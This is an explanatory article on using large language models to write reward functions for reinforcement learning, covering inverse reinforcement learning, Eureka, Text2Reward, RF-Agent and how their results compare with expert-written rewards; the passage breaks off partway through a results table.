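# Using large language models to recover reward functions from demonstrations or task descriptions

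## What does it mean to recover a reward function, and why use a language model?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent such as a robot or a game-playing program learns by trial and error. After each action it receives a number, the reward, and over many attempts it shifts towards the behaviour that collects the most reward. The reward function is the rule that produces these numbers. A person usually writes it, and the agent's final behaviour depends heavily on how well that person has turned the task into a formula. Where no adequate formula exists, researchers can try to recover one by finding a reward function that fits evidence about the task, typically recordings of an expert performing it. In recent years they have also used large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, to write reward functions as short computer programs, starting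 from a description of the task, recordings of an expert, or both.

### A robot that should hop

The Farama Foundation's *Hopper*, a standard test problem, illustrates these terms. It is a simulated robot with a torso, a thigh, a lower leg and a single foot, and its task is to move right by hopping. The agent receives the state as a list of 11 numbers: the height and angle of the torso, the angles of three joints, and six velocities. An action is three numbers between −1 and 1, the torques at those joints. The simulator then computes the state 0.008 seconds later. An episode lasts at most 1,000 such steps, or eight seconds, and ends early if the torso sinks to 0.7 metres or tilts by 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) either way.

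A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses actions. Researchers write it π(a|s), the probability of action a in state s. Running a policy for one episode produces a trajectory, the recorded sequence of states and actions. The benchmark's own reward, which counts as the true reward for this task, gives each step the value

$$r = 1 + \frac{\Delta x}{\Delta t} - 0.001\,\lVert a\rVert^2 .$$

At each time step, the robot receives one point for staying upright, plus its forward speed in metres per second, minus a small penalty for effort. The return is the sum of these rewards over an episode. A robot that balances on the spot for the full eight seconds has a return of about 1,000, and one that hops along at two metres per second has a return of about 3,000. The effort penalty totals at most three points per episode, so it mainly separates policies that are otherwise nearly equal.

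Because both the policy and the physics can involve chance, the quantity to maximise is the expected return, which Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, define with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

$$J(\pi, r) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t)\right].$$

Here τ is a trajectory and T its length. A γ below 1 makes late rewards count for less than early ones.

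Most work on rewards from language models trains policies with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient algorithm from 2017. The policy is a neural network. PPO runs it for some episodes, computes the returns, and adjusts the network so that actions that led to high returns become more probable. It also discourages any single update from changing the policy too much, because a large step based on a noisy estimate can ruin a working policy. The reward is the only part of this procedure that specifies the task.

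The hopper's formula is a shaped reward, which means it gives credit for progress at every step. A sparse reward gives credit only for success, for instance one point if the robot crosses a line ten metres away and zero otherwise. The sparse version is closer to what a designer might want and leaves less room for misunderstanding, but it is much harder to learn from. An untrained hopper falls long before it reaches the line, so every early episode returns zero and gives the algorithm no information about which actions are better.

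### Why rewards are hard to write

Designers therefore shape their rewards, mostly by manual trial and error. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, surveyed 24 reinforcement-learning researchers and practitioners. As cited in *EUREKA* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023), 92% reported designing rewards this way and 89% called the results sub-optimal, though the percentages are rough because the sample was so small. The practice seems to have lasted, since *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) still describes trial and error as what most practitioners do.

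Booth and colleagues also gave 30 participants with training in reinforcement learning an hour to train an agent in a small grid world. The agent should eat as often as possible, but it can eat only when it is not thirsty, and food and water are in different corners. The participants had to assign a reward value to each of four conditions. More than half (53%) submitted a reward function whose best policy was not the one they intended.

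One participant gave −1 to being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 to being hungry with thirst quenched, −0.35 to being fed but thirsty, and 1 to being fed with thirst quenched. Although these look sensible as grades for the four conditions, the agent maximises total reward, so its best policy is to stay at the water and drink indefinitely, collecting 0.3 a step and never looking for food. Booth and colleagues found that 83% of participants graded conditions in this way, and they regard the habit as the main cause of the faulty rewards. The hopper's reward can fail in a similar way. If the bonus for staying upright is raised from 1 to 10, standing still earns 10,000 and hopping at two metres per second earns 12,000, a difference that may not be worth the risk of a fall.

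A reward function can also work for one learner and fail for another. In the same grid world, Booth and colleagues trained agents on a single reward function with two discount factors. The agents were fed for roughly 94,000 training steps when γ was 0.8, but for only about 13,000 when γ was 0.99. So when an agent performs poorly, the reward may be wrong, or it may be a poor match for the algorithm's settings.

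Better tools help somewhat. In an 11-person study, *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) tested a metric that compares a person's ranking of behaviours with the ranking a reward function implies. Participants who had the metric were more likely to pick a reward that improved the policy. However, they were choosing among rewards that someone had already written.

### Learning from an expert instead

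An older approach to the problem is to have an expert demonstrate the task. The simplest method, behavioural cloning, uses no reward function. It trains a policy by supervised learning to predict the expert's action in each recorded state. Its weakness is what Gammelli and colleagues call covariate shift. Suppose the expert hopper never leans more than a few degrees. The cloned policy makes a small error and leans further, reaching states that the recordings don't cover. Its next action there is worse, and the errors compound until it falls. The usual fix is to run the cloned policy, have the expert label the states it reaches, and retrain, which requires the expert to stay available.

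Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) assumes that the expert is maximising some reward and tries to find out which. Gammelli and colleagues illustrate why this is useful with a robot that learns from example routes to cross a city quickly. Cloning teaches it to turn right at a particular junction, whereas a recovered reward could teach it to prefer roads with high speed limits and few stop signs, which still helps at junctions the expert never visited. A reward can also remain valid when the robot's body changes. If the hopper's leg is made heavier, the expert's torques are wrong, but the goal is still to move forward and stay upright.

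Formally, IRL looks for a reward R under which the expert's policy π_E does at least as well as any other policy. Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, give the classical objective, which amounts to a contest:

$$\max_{R}\;\min_{\pi}\;\big[\,J(\pi_E, R) - J(\pi, R)\,\big].$$

For a given R, the inner step finds the policy that beats the expert by the widest margin. The expert's own policy is always available, so the bracket is never above zero, and it equals zero exactly when no policy beats the expert. The outer step changes R to close the gap. If the current R rewards only staying upright, a robot that stands still will match or beat an expert that hops and occasionally falls. The next R must reward something the expert does and the standing robot does not, such as forward speed. Practical algorithms alternate between these two steps, and they need a lot of computation because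 every round involves more reinforcement learning. The objective also has more than one solution (a reward of zero everywhere satisfies it), so demonstrations alone cannot identify the expert's reward.

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016, trains two neural networks in turn, a discriminator and the learner's policy. The discriminator receives a state and an action and estimates the probability that they came from the expert. The higher that probability is for the learner's own behaviour, the higher the learner's reward. Early in training, the discriminator might distinguish a learning hopper from the expert by its tilt, and later only by its rhythm. Since the learner practises in the simulator, it experiences the consequences of its own errors, which a cloned policy never does during training. If the imitation becomes perfect, the discriminator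 can do no better than output one half everywhere. A constant reward is useless for training a new agent, so GAIL produces a good policy but little that could be called a recovered reward.

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), from Fu and colleagues in 2018, changes the form of the discriminator so that a reward survives the contest. In the version that Sapora and colleagues use,

$$D(s,a) = \frac{\exp r(s)}{\exp r(s) + \pi(a \mid s)} .$$

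The learner's probability π(a|s) is already known, so only r has to be fitted. Rearranging gives log D − log(1 − D) = r(s) − log π(a|s), so the discriminator's log-odds equal the reward minus the log-probability that the learner would take that action. Even when the discriminator can no longer tell learner from expert, r need not be constant. The aim is a reward that captures the goal separately from the physics of one environment and so transfers to another. However, r is usually still a neural network, and nobody can tell from its weights whether it rewards speed or some accidental feature of the recordings.

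### What a language model adds

A neural reward starts from random weights, so everything it encodes has to come from the demonstrations. A language model already has a lot of prior knowledge, because its training text includes physics, robotics papers and the code of earlier projects. Given the words "make the robot hop forward", it can propose a term for speed, a bonus for staying upright and a penalty for effort before any agent has trained. This prior knowledge also complicates the evidence, because the hopper's formula is on a public web page and a model that writes it down may be reproducing it from its training data. Sapora and colleagues reduced this risk in one set of tests by including three custom levels that do not appear in public repositories.

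The other addition is the form of the answer. A language model can write the reward as a program. For the hopper, something very close to the true reward fits in a few lines of Python:

```python
def reward(state, action):
    height, tilt, speed = state[0], state[1], state[5]
    upright = height > 0.7 and abs(tilt) < 0.2
    return float(upright) + speed - 0.001 * sum(a * a for a in action)
```

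A person can read this code, run it on a recorded trajectory, and change the 0.7 if it looks wrong. Code also suits rewards because, as Sapora and colleagues argue, a reward function is often far simpler than the policies that maximise it. For example, the reward for hopping takes only four lines, but a policy that hops needs a neural network.

Gradient descent, the standard way to tune a neural network, cannot adjust a reward function written as code, so researchers use evolutionary search instead. They keep a set of candidate reward functions, have the language model rewrite the better ones, score the results and discard the worst. The choice of score distinguishes two problems that are easy to confuse.

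### Reward design and inverse reinforcement learning

In reward design, the search has access to a measure of success. Ma and colleagues build on a definition from Singh and colleagues (2010) with four components: a world M made up of states, actions and the rules that link them; a space of possible reward functions; a learning algorithm 𝒜_M that turns a reward function R into a policy; and a task score F that assigns one number to any finished policy. The goal is to find

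$$R^{*} = \arg\max_{R}\; F\big(\mathcal{A}_M(R)\big).$$

Ma and colleagues add a written description of the task and require R to be code. The search can submit policies to be scored by F but cannot read the formula behind it. In their method, Eureka, the language model writes a candidate reward, PPO trains a policy on it, the simulator measures F, and the result guides the next round of candidates. For the hopper, F might be the distance covered in eight seconds, so a candidate that rewards standing still too much would lead to a short distance.

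In IRL, the model receives recordings of the expert hopping but no task score. In the strictest version, it also gets no task description, so it isn't told that distance matters. The search has to evaluate candidate reward functions by how well they account for the recordings. GRACE, from Sapora and colleagues, is an IRL method.

Only IRL recovers a reward function in the strict sense, because it has to infer what the expert was pursuing. It can be wrong about that even when its agent performs well. In reward design, somebody already has a way to measure success, and the search looks for a reward that is easier to learn from. That reward may differ from the true reward in every term and still be a perfect solution, provided the resulting policy scores well. This difference matters when comparing results, because a method that queries the success measure F during its search directly optimises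 the quantity on which researchers will later judge it, and IRL methods can't query F.

### The test environments

Four families of simulated tasks recur in this research. MuJoCo is a physics simulator for jointed bodies, and its standard tasks include a hopper, a two-legged walker, a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid. IsaacGym simulates many copies of a robot at once on graphics processors, which Ma and colleagues say speeds up learning by a factor of up to a thousand. BabyAI, which builds on a grid-world library called MiniGrid, generates small mazes in which an agent must follow an instruction, such as going to a particular object. AndroidWorld is a simulated Android phone on which an agent completes everyday tasks by operating the apps.

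## How does a language model turn a task description into a reward?

Between March and October 2023, researchers gave language models a growing role in writing rewards. The models first answered yes-or-no questions about an agent's behaviour, then set the numbers in a prepared formula, then wrote the whole function, and finally revised it in light of training results. Later systems mostly change how the revision works. *A Survey of Robot-Learning Techniques* (Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues, 2026) still lists three of the 2023 systems as representatives of rewards written by language models. However, where several systems illustrate the same point, its selection favours the earliest or most influential one, so the list shows where the methods came from rather than which work best now.

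### The model as judge

In the simplest arrangement, the language model judges the agent's behavior itself instead of writing a reward formula. Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Design with Language Models*, prompted OpenAI's GPT-3 with a description of the task, the user's objective, an account of what the agent did in an episode, and a question asking whether this met the objective. One small program, written by hand for each task, turns the episode into words, and another turns the model's answer into a reward of 1 or 0. Any reinforcement-learning algorithm can then learn from that reward.

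This suits objectives that are easier to recognise than to define. In one task, an agent called Alice learns to negotiate, and the user wants her to be versatile. Nobody has a formula for versatility, but the user can supply an example of a versatile negotiation with a short explanation. Each time Alice finishes a negotiation, it goes into the prompt alongside that example. For a well-known concept, a description is enough. In simple two-player games, Kwon and colleagues asked for Pareto-optimal outcomes, where neither player could do better without the other doing worse, and gave only a definition.

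In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other rejects the split, both get nothing. The agent had to learn a particular user's threshold for rejecting offers, such as 30% of the total. With ten labelled examples, GPT-3 and a small classifier trained on the same examples judged proposals about equally well. With a single example, GPT-3 stayed accurate if the example came with an explanation, but without one its accuracy fell by about 32% on average. Much of the information about the reward therefore came from the user's explanation, which the classifier could not use.

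Direct judging has serious drawbacks for robots. An eight-second hopper episode contains 1,000 states of 11 numbers each, which a program would have to condense into readable text. A single verdict at the end of an episode is also a sparse reward, which is hard for an untrained agent to learn from. And the model has to judge every new episode. Even in the Ultimatum Game, Kwon and colleagues saved money by collecting GPT-3's answers to 50 proposals in advance and reusing them as rewards. Control tasks need far more episodes than that, so robotics researchers began having the model write the reward once, as code that a simulator can run as often as necessary.

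### Filling in a template

Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, took a cautious step in that direction. People wrote the terms of the reward in advance, and the language model, GPT-4, chose their settings. Every reward has the form

$$R(s,a) = -\sum_i w_i\, n_i\big(r_i(s,a,\psi_i)\big).$$

Each r_i measures how far some quantity, such as the height of the robot's torso, is from a target ψ_i. The function n_i turns that error into a nonnegative penalty, and w_i is the penalty's weight. The highest possible reward is therefore zero, reached when every quantity is on target. The model sets the targets and can switch terms off by setting their weights to zero.

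Suppose the user tells a four-legged robot to stand on its back feet like a human. According to the prompt, the robot's torso is about 0.3 metres high on all fours and about 0.65 metres high when upright. The target height should therefore be 0.65 metres, and the target pitch should be 90 degrees upward, or π/2 radians. Each penalty is the squared error multiplied by a weight, which by default is 1.0 for height and 0.6 for pitch. On all fours, the robot's reward from these two terms is −(0.35² + 0.6 × (π/2)²), or about −1.6. If it rears up to 45 degrees with its torso at 0.5 metres, the reward rises to about −0.4. The reward therefore reflects partial success, even though the user never mentioned heights or angles.

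GPT-4 produces the settings in two stages. It first fills in a form describing the motion, with blanks for the torso's height and tilt, the direction of travel, and the position and rhythm of each foot. Given a second prompt, it then translates the completed form into calls to a few permitted functions. Describing the motion first helps because the model can do this more reliably than it can set reward parameters directly. When Yu and colleagues skipped the form and told the system to open a drawer, the resulting reward often had a term for the drawer being open but none for moving the hand to the handle.

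Language to Rewards passes the reward to a planner, whereas the other systems in this section that write rewards for robots use it to train a policy. The planner uses the simulator to find a good sequence of actions over a short horizon, carries out the first action, and plans again from the new state. The user sees the result almost at once and can correct it in words. Yu and colleagues used four successive instructions to teach the four-legged robot to moonwalk, each adjusting the existing settings.

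The template keeps the model from writing nonsense, but it also limits what a reward can express. People must write a new template for each type of robot, and the rewards cannot change over time, for example by first rewarding the robot for reaching an object and later for lifting it. Ma and colleagues found another limit when they rebuilt the method to compare it with Eureka on the task of making a humanoid run as fast as possible. The template had no term for maximising speed, so the model set a speed of 3.6, along with a torso height of 1.1 and a heading straight towards the target. A robot that ran faster than 3.6 would lose reward, because the speed term penalises any difference from that value. Yu and colleagues named rewards written from scratch as the next goal.

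### Writing the whole function

*Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) removed the template. GPT-4 receives an instruction, such as "Pick up cube A and lift it up by 0.2 meters", and writes a complete Python function. The function has to refer to the simulator's quantities by name, so an expert on the simulator describes the environment to GPT-4 as a set of short Python classes. In these classes, a robot has a gripper position and joint velocities, a cube has a position and a velocity, and a function checks whether the gripper is holding an object. This description is shorter than a full list of variables and resembles code that appears often in the model's training data.

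The prompt also lists the usual parts of a reward for handling objects: the distance from gripper to object, the distance from the object to its goal, and a penalty for large actions. It recommends dividing the reward into stages, written as nested conditions. The system can also retrieve one worked example from a library of earlier tasks by comparing the new instruction with the stored ones, excluding the expert's solution to the current task. If the code crashes, the system returns the error message to the model for correction, which cut the share of faulty programs from 10% to nearly zero. This check doesn't catch programs that run but reward the wrong thing.

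The cube-lifting task shows what the retrieved example contributes. Without an example, GPT-4 wrote a weighted sum in which every term is always active: a penalty for the gripper's distance from the cube, a bonus for holding the cube, and a penalty for the cube's distance from the goal height. Another line, which is commented as keeping the cube at the goal height, adds a bonus of 0.1 times any height above the goal. That line has almost no effect, because the bonus is zero at the goal and cancels only a quarter of the distance penalty above it.

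Given an example, GPT-4 wrote a staged reward. The reward is 5 if the cube is high enough and the robot is still. Otherwise, it includes a term 1 − tanh(5d), where d is the gripper's distance from the cube in metres. This term is 0.10 at 30 centimetres, 0.54 at 10 centimetres and 1 at zero distance. A grasp adds 1, and a similar term for the cube's height applies only once the cube is grasped. An incomplete attempt can receive at most 3 per step, so finishing always gives a higher reward per step than staying close to completion. The constants match those in the benchmark's expert reward for a related task, Pick Cube, which was probably the example the system retrieved. If so, the shaping in this version comes partly from a human expert, and its results are weaker evidence of what the model can do alone.

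The programs can also be odd. To make a hopper robot do a back flip, GPT-4 wrote a reward function that adds reward for forward movement and for rotation speed at the foot joint in either direction, and subtracts large penalties if the body is too low or too slow. No term measures which way the torso turns. Yet Xie and colleagues, who judged the videos themselves, counted a back flip in all 100 test episodes. The code alone therefore does not explain why the robot flips backwards.

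Text2Reward relies on people to improve its rewards. A user watches a video of the trained agent and describes what is wrong, without needing to read the code. In one task, the robot had to stack one cube on another and let go. After the first round of training, it stacked the cube but kept hold of it, so the user said it should release the cube. GPT-4's revised function gives a reward of 5 for a stable stack and another 5 once the gripper has let go. The user then reported that the robot succeeded only some of the time and asked for a denser reward, and the model added more terms for opening the gripper. Each round of feedback requires a full training run and a person to watch the result.

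### Revising the function after training

Eureka, from October 2023, automated that loop. It does not need an expert's description of the environment or a worked example, but it does need the task score F. The search by Ma and colleagues runs as follows:

1. A script extracts the part of the simulator's source code that computes the agent's observations. The extract shows the names and types of the available variables but leaves out any existing reward.
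2. GPT-4 receives this code, a description of the task and some general advice on format, and writes 16 candidates independently. Each must return the total reward and, separately, the value of every component.
3. PPO trains one policy on each candidate that runs, and the simulator measures F for each policy.
4. The search keeps the candidate with the highest F and discards the other 15.
5. A program turns the winner's training record into text. For each component, and for F, it lists the values at regular intervals along with the maximum, mean and minimum.
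6. GPT-4 receives the winning code and this summary, and writes 16 revised candidates.

Steps 3 to 6 repeat until the search has completed five iterations. The prompt contains only the latest winner and its summary, so GPT-4 has no record of earlier attempts. The search then returns the best candidate from all five iterations. Because a search can get stuck with a poor early winner, Ma and colleagues ran five searches for each task.

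Drawing 16 candidates at a time also makes it likely that at least one will run. If 70% of candidates crashed, the chance of all 16 crashing would be 0.7¹⁶, or about 0.3%. In practice, the first batch contained at least one working program in every environment.

The summary of training is useful because F is a single number, which isn't enough to work out what to change. Suppose a candidate for the hopper produces a robot that stands still. F, the distance covered, is close to zero, which could have many causes. The summary would show the upright bonus at its maximum from early in training and the speed component flat near zero. The revision prompt contains rules for such patterns. If a component hardly changes, the model should rescale, rewrite or drop it. If one component is much larger than the rest, the model should shrink it. If the success rate stays near zero, the model should rewrite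 the whole function.

Ma and colleagues tested this by removing the component values from the summary and leaving only F. They used a normalised score, where 0 is the performance of an agent trained directly on F and 1 is that of an agent trained on the human expert's reward. Across the IsaacGym tasks, the average score fell by 28.6%, and it fell further on tasks with more variables. So the model's revisions depend at least partly on details of training.

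They also tested whether revision works better than drawing more first attempts. On both of their sets of tasks, a batch of 32 first attempts did worse than two iterations of 16, which use the same number of candidates. The gain from the second iteration therefore did not come only from having more candidates. The comparison covers only the first two of the five iterations.

### One reward, edited

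Ma and colleagues give an example of the edits that accumulate during a search. A robot hand must turn an object to a target orientation. The first version of the reward is the sum of two terms. One is exp(−20ρ), where ρ measures the difference between the current and target orientations and runs from 0 to 1. The other is based directly on d, the distance from the object to the nearest fingertip.

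One edit raises a constant, which the code calls a temperature, from 20 to 30. This lowers the rotation term from 0.14 to 0.05 when ρ is 0.1, but only from 0.82 to 0.74 when ρ is 0.01. The object must now be closer to its target for the reward to be large. The drawback is that the reward is now nearly flat when the object is far from the target, where an untrained hand starts.

Another edit replaces the raw distance d in the distance term with exp(−10d), which lies between 0 and 1 and is largest when a fingertip is at the object. The two terms are now on the same scale, so neither can dominate the other simply because of its units.

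The last edit adds a penalty for spinning the object too fast and gives each term a weight:

$$R = 0.5\,e^{-30\rho} + 0.3\,e^{-10d} - 0.2\,p(\omega).$$

Here ω is the object's angular speed, and the penalty p(ω) is zero up to a threshold of 0.5 and exp(−5(ω − 0.5)) above it. Contrary to what its name suggests, the penalty is largest just above the threshold and shrinks as the object spins faster. At a speed of 1.5, it is less than 1% of its maximum. A person who read only the variable names would misunderstand this reward. Eureka selects candidates by how well the trained policy scores, and nothing in the search checks whether a term matches its label.

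Eureka can also work without F. A person then watches the agent and writes feedback to replace the automatic summary, much as in Text2Reward. The model writes one candidate per round in this setup instead of 16. Alternatively, the search can start from a human-written reward, which replaces the first iteration.

### Searching a tree of rewards

Eureka's search is greedy, as it keeps only the best candidate from each round. A candidate with a good idea but a badly chosen constant may score poorly and be discarded, even though one more edit would have put it ahead. REvolve, a later system, keeps a population of rewards and combines them. In *RF-Agent*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that both approaches waste information about how earlier edits turned out, and instead use Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from game-playing programs.

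In RF-Agent, every reward function is a node in a tree, and its children are edited versions of it. A node stores the code, a sentence or so on the design idea, the task score F and the summary of training. The search starts at the root and moves down the tree, choosing at each level the child c of parent p with the highest value of

$$\mathrm{UCT}(c) = \frac{Q(c)-Q_{\min}}{Q_{\max}-Q_{\min}} + \lambda\left(\sqrt{\frac{2\log\big(N(p)+1\big)}{N(c)}} + \sigma\big(v_{\text{self}}(c)\big)\right).$$

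Q(c) reflects how well this reward and its descendants have scored, and the fraction rescales it to between 0 and 1. N counts visits, so the square root is large for a child that the search has rarely tried. The last term is a score that the language model gives its own reward. The weight λ shrinks steadily, so the search shifts from trying new branches to improving the best ones.

Suppose a parent has nine visits, and the model's own score is left out. Child A has a rescaled value of 0.9 and six visits, while child B has a value of 0.5 and one visit. With λ at 0.5, A gets 1.34 and B gets 1.57, so the search explores B despite its lower value. Once λ has fallen to 0.1, A gets 0.99 and B gets 0.71, so the search returns to A. Eureka would have kept A and discarded B at the start.

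When the search reaches a node with no children, the language model writes new rewards from it. Gao and colleagues use five kinds of edit, which differ in what the model receives and what it has to do.

| Edit | What the model receives | What it has to write |
|---|---|---|
| Structural mutation | The parent | A version with components added or removed |
| Parameter mutation | The parent | A version with different constants and weights |
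| Crossover | The parent and some of the highest-scoring rewards in the tree | A combination of their best components |
| Path reasoning | The parent and its ancestors, in order | A next step based on how earlier edits turned out |
| Different thought | The parent and rewards from other branches | A reward with a different structure from all of these |

PPO then trains a policy on each new reward. The results pass back up the tree, moving each ancestor's Q part of the way towards the Q of its best child. A weak reward can therefore gain value when one of its descendants does well, which is information that a greedy search discards.

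In one search, the task was for two hands to grip a cup by its handles and swing it round. A structural mutation added a term for the distance to the handles. Crossover with high-scoring rewards then changed some constants and added a term to steady the cup's rotation. Finally, path reasoning added a term to steady the cup's movement through space. The resulting reward performed well.

The model's own score is meant for the early stages of hard tasks, when almost every policy fails and F is near zero for all of them, so Q can't guide the search. RF-Agent prompts the model to consider how an expert would do the task and then estimate how likely the reward is to produce an expert-level policy. The model is again judging directly, but it judges the reward code rather than an agent's behaviour, and its score is used only to guide the search. The score's weight shrinks with λ, so the search relies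 increasingly on measured results.

Code often drifts from the idea it was supposed to implement, especially after the model has fixed a crash. Later edits rely on the stored ideas, so RF-Agent also has the model rewrite the description to match the code once it runs. None of this reduces the amount of training, because each new reward still needs its own policy. The argument for RF-Agent is that it finds better rewards within the same number of attempts.

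### Rewarding progress through stages

Zhang, Gao and colleagues avoid the search in *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models*. They ask the model to measure progress on the task, which is easier than writing a reward. In a single response, GPT-4o divides the task into stages, such as "move to object", "grasp object" and "move to goal", and writes two functions. One determines the current stage from the state, and the other, Φ(s), measures progress. Progress should run from 0 to 1 within each stage, and each completed stage counts as 1, so an agent halfway through the third stage has made 2.5 stages of progress.

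The reward at each step is the change in progress, plus a bonus when the environment's own test reports success:

$$r_t = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t) + \mathbb{1}[\text{success}]\cdot r_{\text{bonus}}.$$

This form has a useful property, which Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999. Adding up the discounted progress terms over an episode of T steps, everything in the middle cancels:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^{T}\,\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

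The second term on the right depends only on where the episode starts, and the first shrinks as the episode gets longer. With a discount factor of 0.99 and episodes of 500 steps, which Zhang and colleagues list among their settings, γᵀ is below 0.01. That leaves only the success bonus to distinguish one policy from another. The progress function can therefore make the task easier to learn without changing which policy is best.

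Rewarding progress directly lets an agent collect reward for as long as it stays close to the goal without finishing. When Zhang and colleagues tried this, the success rate rose at first and then fell while the total reward kept growing. With the difference formula, an agent that hovers in one place gains nothing and loses a little reward to discounting.

The system also gives the policy the current stage, by converting the stage's name into a list of numbers and adding that list to the observations. The stage function is ordinary code, so the language model does not have to monitor the agent during training.

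In this design, the success test defines the goal rather than the model, whose program only provides guidance along the way. This is fortunate, because the progress function that Zhang and colleagues print for picking up an object and moving it to a goal has at least two apparent faults. In the first stage, the function compares the gripper's distance from the object with the gripper's distance from the object's original position. These distances are equal until the object moves, so the agent earns no credit for approaching it. The function also returns a progress of 1 when the final stage begins, although the previous stage starts at 2, so the agent loses progress by reaching the final stage.

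The 1999 result holds even for a progress function as flawed as this one, so the best policy is still one that succeeds. But the result doesn't guarantee that the agent will learn quickly. Zhang and colleagues also show that, for a standard learning algorithm, adding the progress terms is equivalent to including Φ(s) in the initial estimate of how valuable each situation is. A good progress function therefore speeds up learning, while a bad one gives the agent false estimates that it has to correct through experience.

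## How well do agents trained on rewards from descriptions perform?

On many simulated robot tasks, agents trained on rewards written by a language model now match or beat agents trained on rewards written by experts. Most of this evidence comes from methods that measure each candidate reward's task score, F, during the search. There is less evidence for tasks where nobody can supply such a score.

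### Eureka against human experts

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 tasks with 10 robots, using GPT-4 to write the rewards. Nine tasks come with IsaacGym and include balancing a pole on a cart, opening a cabinet and making a humanoid run as fast as possible. The other 20 come from a benchmark in which two five-fingered robot hands work together, for example to stack blocks or take the cap off a bottle. The benchmarks supply a task score and a shaped reward for every task.

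On the two-handed tasks the score is a success rate, but on the IsaacGym tasks it varies. For a running robot it is forward speed, and for a quadcopter it is minus the distance from the target. To compare such tasks, Ma and colleagues use a human-normalised score:

$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{\text{method} - \text{sparse}}{|\text{human} - \text{sparse}|}.$$

Here "method", "human" and "sparse" are the task scores of agents trained on the generated reward, the expert's reward and F, respectively. For the four-legged "ant", Gao and colleagues later reported scores of 5.77 for Eureka with GPT-4o, 6.75 for the human reward and 0.14 for training directly on F. Eureka's normalised score is therefore (5.77 − 0.14) / (6.75 − 0.14), or 0.85, which means it scored 85% of the way from the F baseline to the human one.

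Ma and colleagues report that Eureka beat human-written rewards on 83% of the 29 tasks they tested, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. Eureka matched or beat the human-written rewards on all nine IsaacGym tasks and on 15 of the 20 two-handed ones. Those 24 tasks are 83% of the total, so the reported 83% appears to include ties.

The 52% average also depends on how Ma and colleagues treated outliers. They limited each task's normalised score to between 0 and 3 before averaging. One of Eureka's rewards for the cabinet task scored 11.98, which would have added about 31 percentage points to the average without the upper limit. The lower limit favours Eureka, because a reward that did worse than direct training on F counts as zero instead of a negative score.

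Further tests support the main result. Language to Rewards did far worse than Eureka on the complex tasks, even though Ma and colleagues built its templates largely from the terms of the human rewards. Eureka's scores fell with the weaker GPT-3.5 but still matched or exceeded human level on most IsaacGym tasks. In MuJoCo, another simulator with a different code format, Eureka's humanoid agent reached a forward speed of 7.68, compared with 5.92 for an agent trained on the official human reward.

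Eureka also produced the reward for a simulated hand that spins a pen between its fingers, which no earlier system had done. The reward alone was not enough, because a policy trained on the spinning sequence from the start could not complete a single cycle. The successful policy was first trained to turn the pen to random orientations, and then trained on the spinning sequence with the same reward.

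### Is the comparison fair?

Eureka had a large advantage over the human experts because its search repeatedly used the same task score that Ma and colleagues used for the final evaluation. Its five searches per task could try up to 400 candidates in total, and the main results report the best of the five. The human reward was a single function written without a comparable search. The result shows that GPT-4 can beat one expert's reward when it gets hundreds of scored attempts, but on average Eureka's first iteration was below human level.

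A candidate reward can win the search because its single training run happened to go well, so for the final evaluation Ma and colleagues trained five new policies on each final reward and averaged the results. For each run, they used the highest task score among ten checkpoints (copies of the policy saved at regular intervals). A policy whose success rate swings between 40% and 80% therefore scores 80%, higher than one that holds steady at 70%. The same rule applies to every method, but it favours erratic training, and on the two-handed tasks Eureka's training curves were less smooth than those of the human-written rewards.

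Ma and colleagues can reasonably defend their comparison with human-written rewards. The researchers who wrote those rewards were active in reinforcement learning and had designed the tasks. Eureka kept the PPO settings that had been tuned for the human rewards, which may also explain its rougher training curves. Both benchmarks appeared around or after GPT-4's training-data cutoff, so the model is unlikely to have memorised their rewards, although teaching robots to run is a much older task.

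Access to F is also much less useful without a good shaped reward. When Gao and colleagues trained a robot hand directly on the number of times in a row it turned an object to its target, the hand averaged 0.03 successes, compared with 11.41 under the human reward. The language model therefore contributes something F alone doesn't.

Some of the human experts' rewards were poor, which limits what the result shows about human experts. In one two-handed task, the robot must hold a kettle in one hand and a bucket in the other, and pour. The human reward adds up the right fingertips' distances from the kettle's handle and the left fingertips' distances from the bucket's handle, and penalises both totals. It also rewards bringing the spout to the bucket, but only when both totals are below 0.7. In a training record that Ma and colleagues print, the left hand's total averaged 0.88, so the agent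 rarely received any reward for pouring. The success rate was 11% with the human reward and 91% after one round of Eureka's edits.

When Ma and colleagues started Eureka from the human reward on several two-handed tasks, the resulting reward beat both the human reward and Eureka's unaided search on every task. They suggest that designers usually know which quantities matter but are less skilled at combining them. Part of Eureka's lead therefore probably comes from tuning that the human rewards never received. Measuring that part would require giving a human expert the same number of attempts and the same feedback.

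### Later comparisons with expert rewards

Xie and colleagues reported that Text2Reward, which doesn't use a task score to search for rewards, produced rewards that did as well as or better than expert-written ones on 13 of 17 manipulation tasks.

Gao and colleagues compared RF-Agent, the tree-search method, with Eureka, REvolve and human rewards on 17 tasks. Seven are IsaacGym tasks, on which each search could try 80 candidates. The table gives the task scores with GPT-4o as the language model. The last column is calculated from the others.

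| Task | Sparse | Human | Eureka | REvolve | RF-Agent | RF-Agent, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant: run fast | 0.14 | 6.75 | 5.77 | 5.90 | 7.10 | 1.05 |
| Anymal: follow target velocities | −2.05 | −0.03 | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 | 1.01 |
| Humanoid: run fast | 3.01 | 5.89 | 5.44 | 4.87 | 6.37 | 1.17 |
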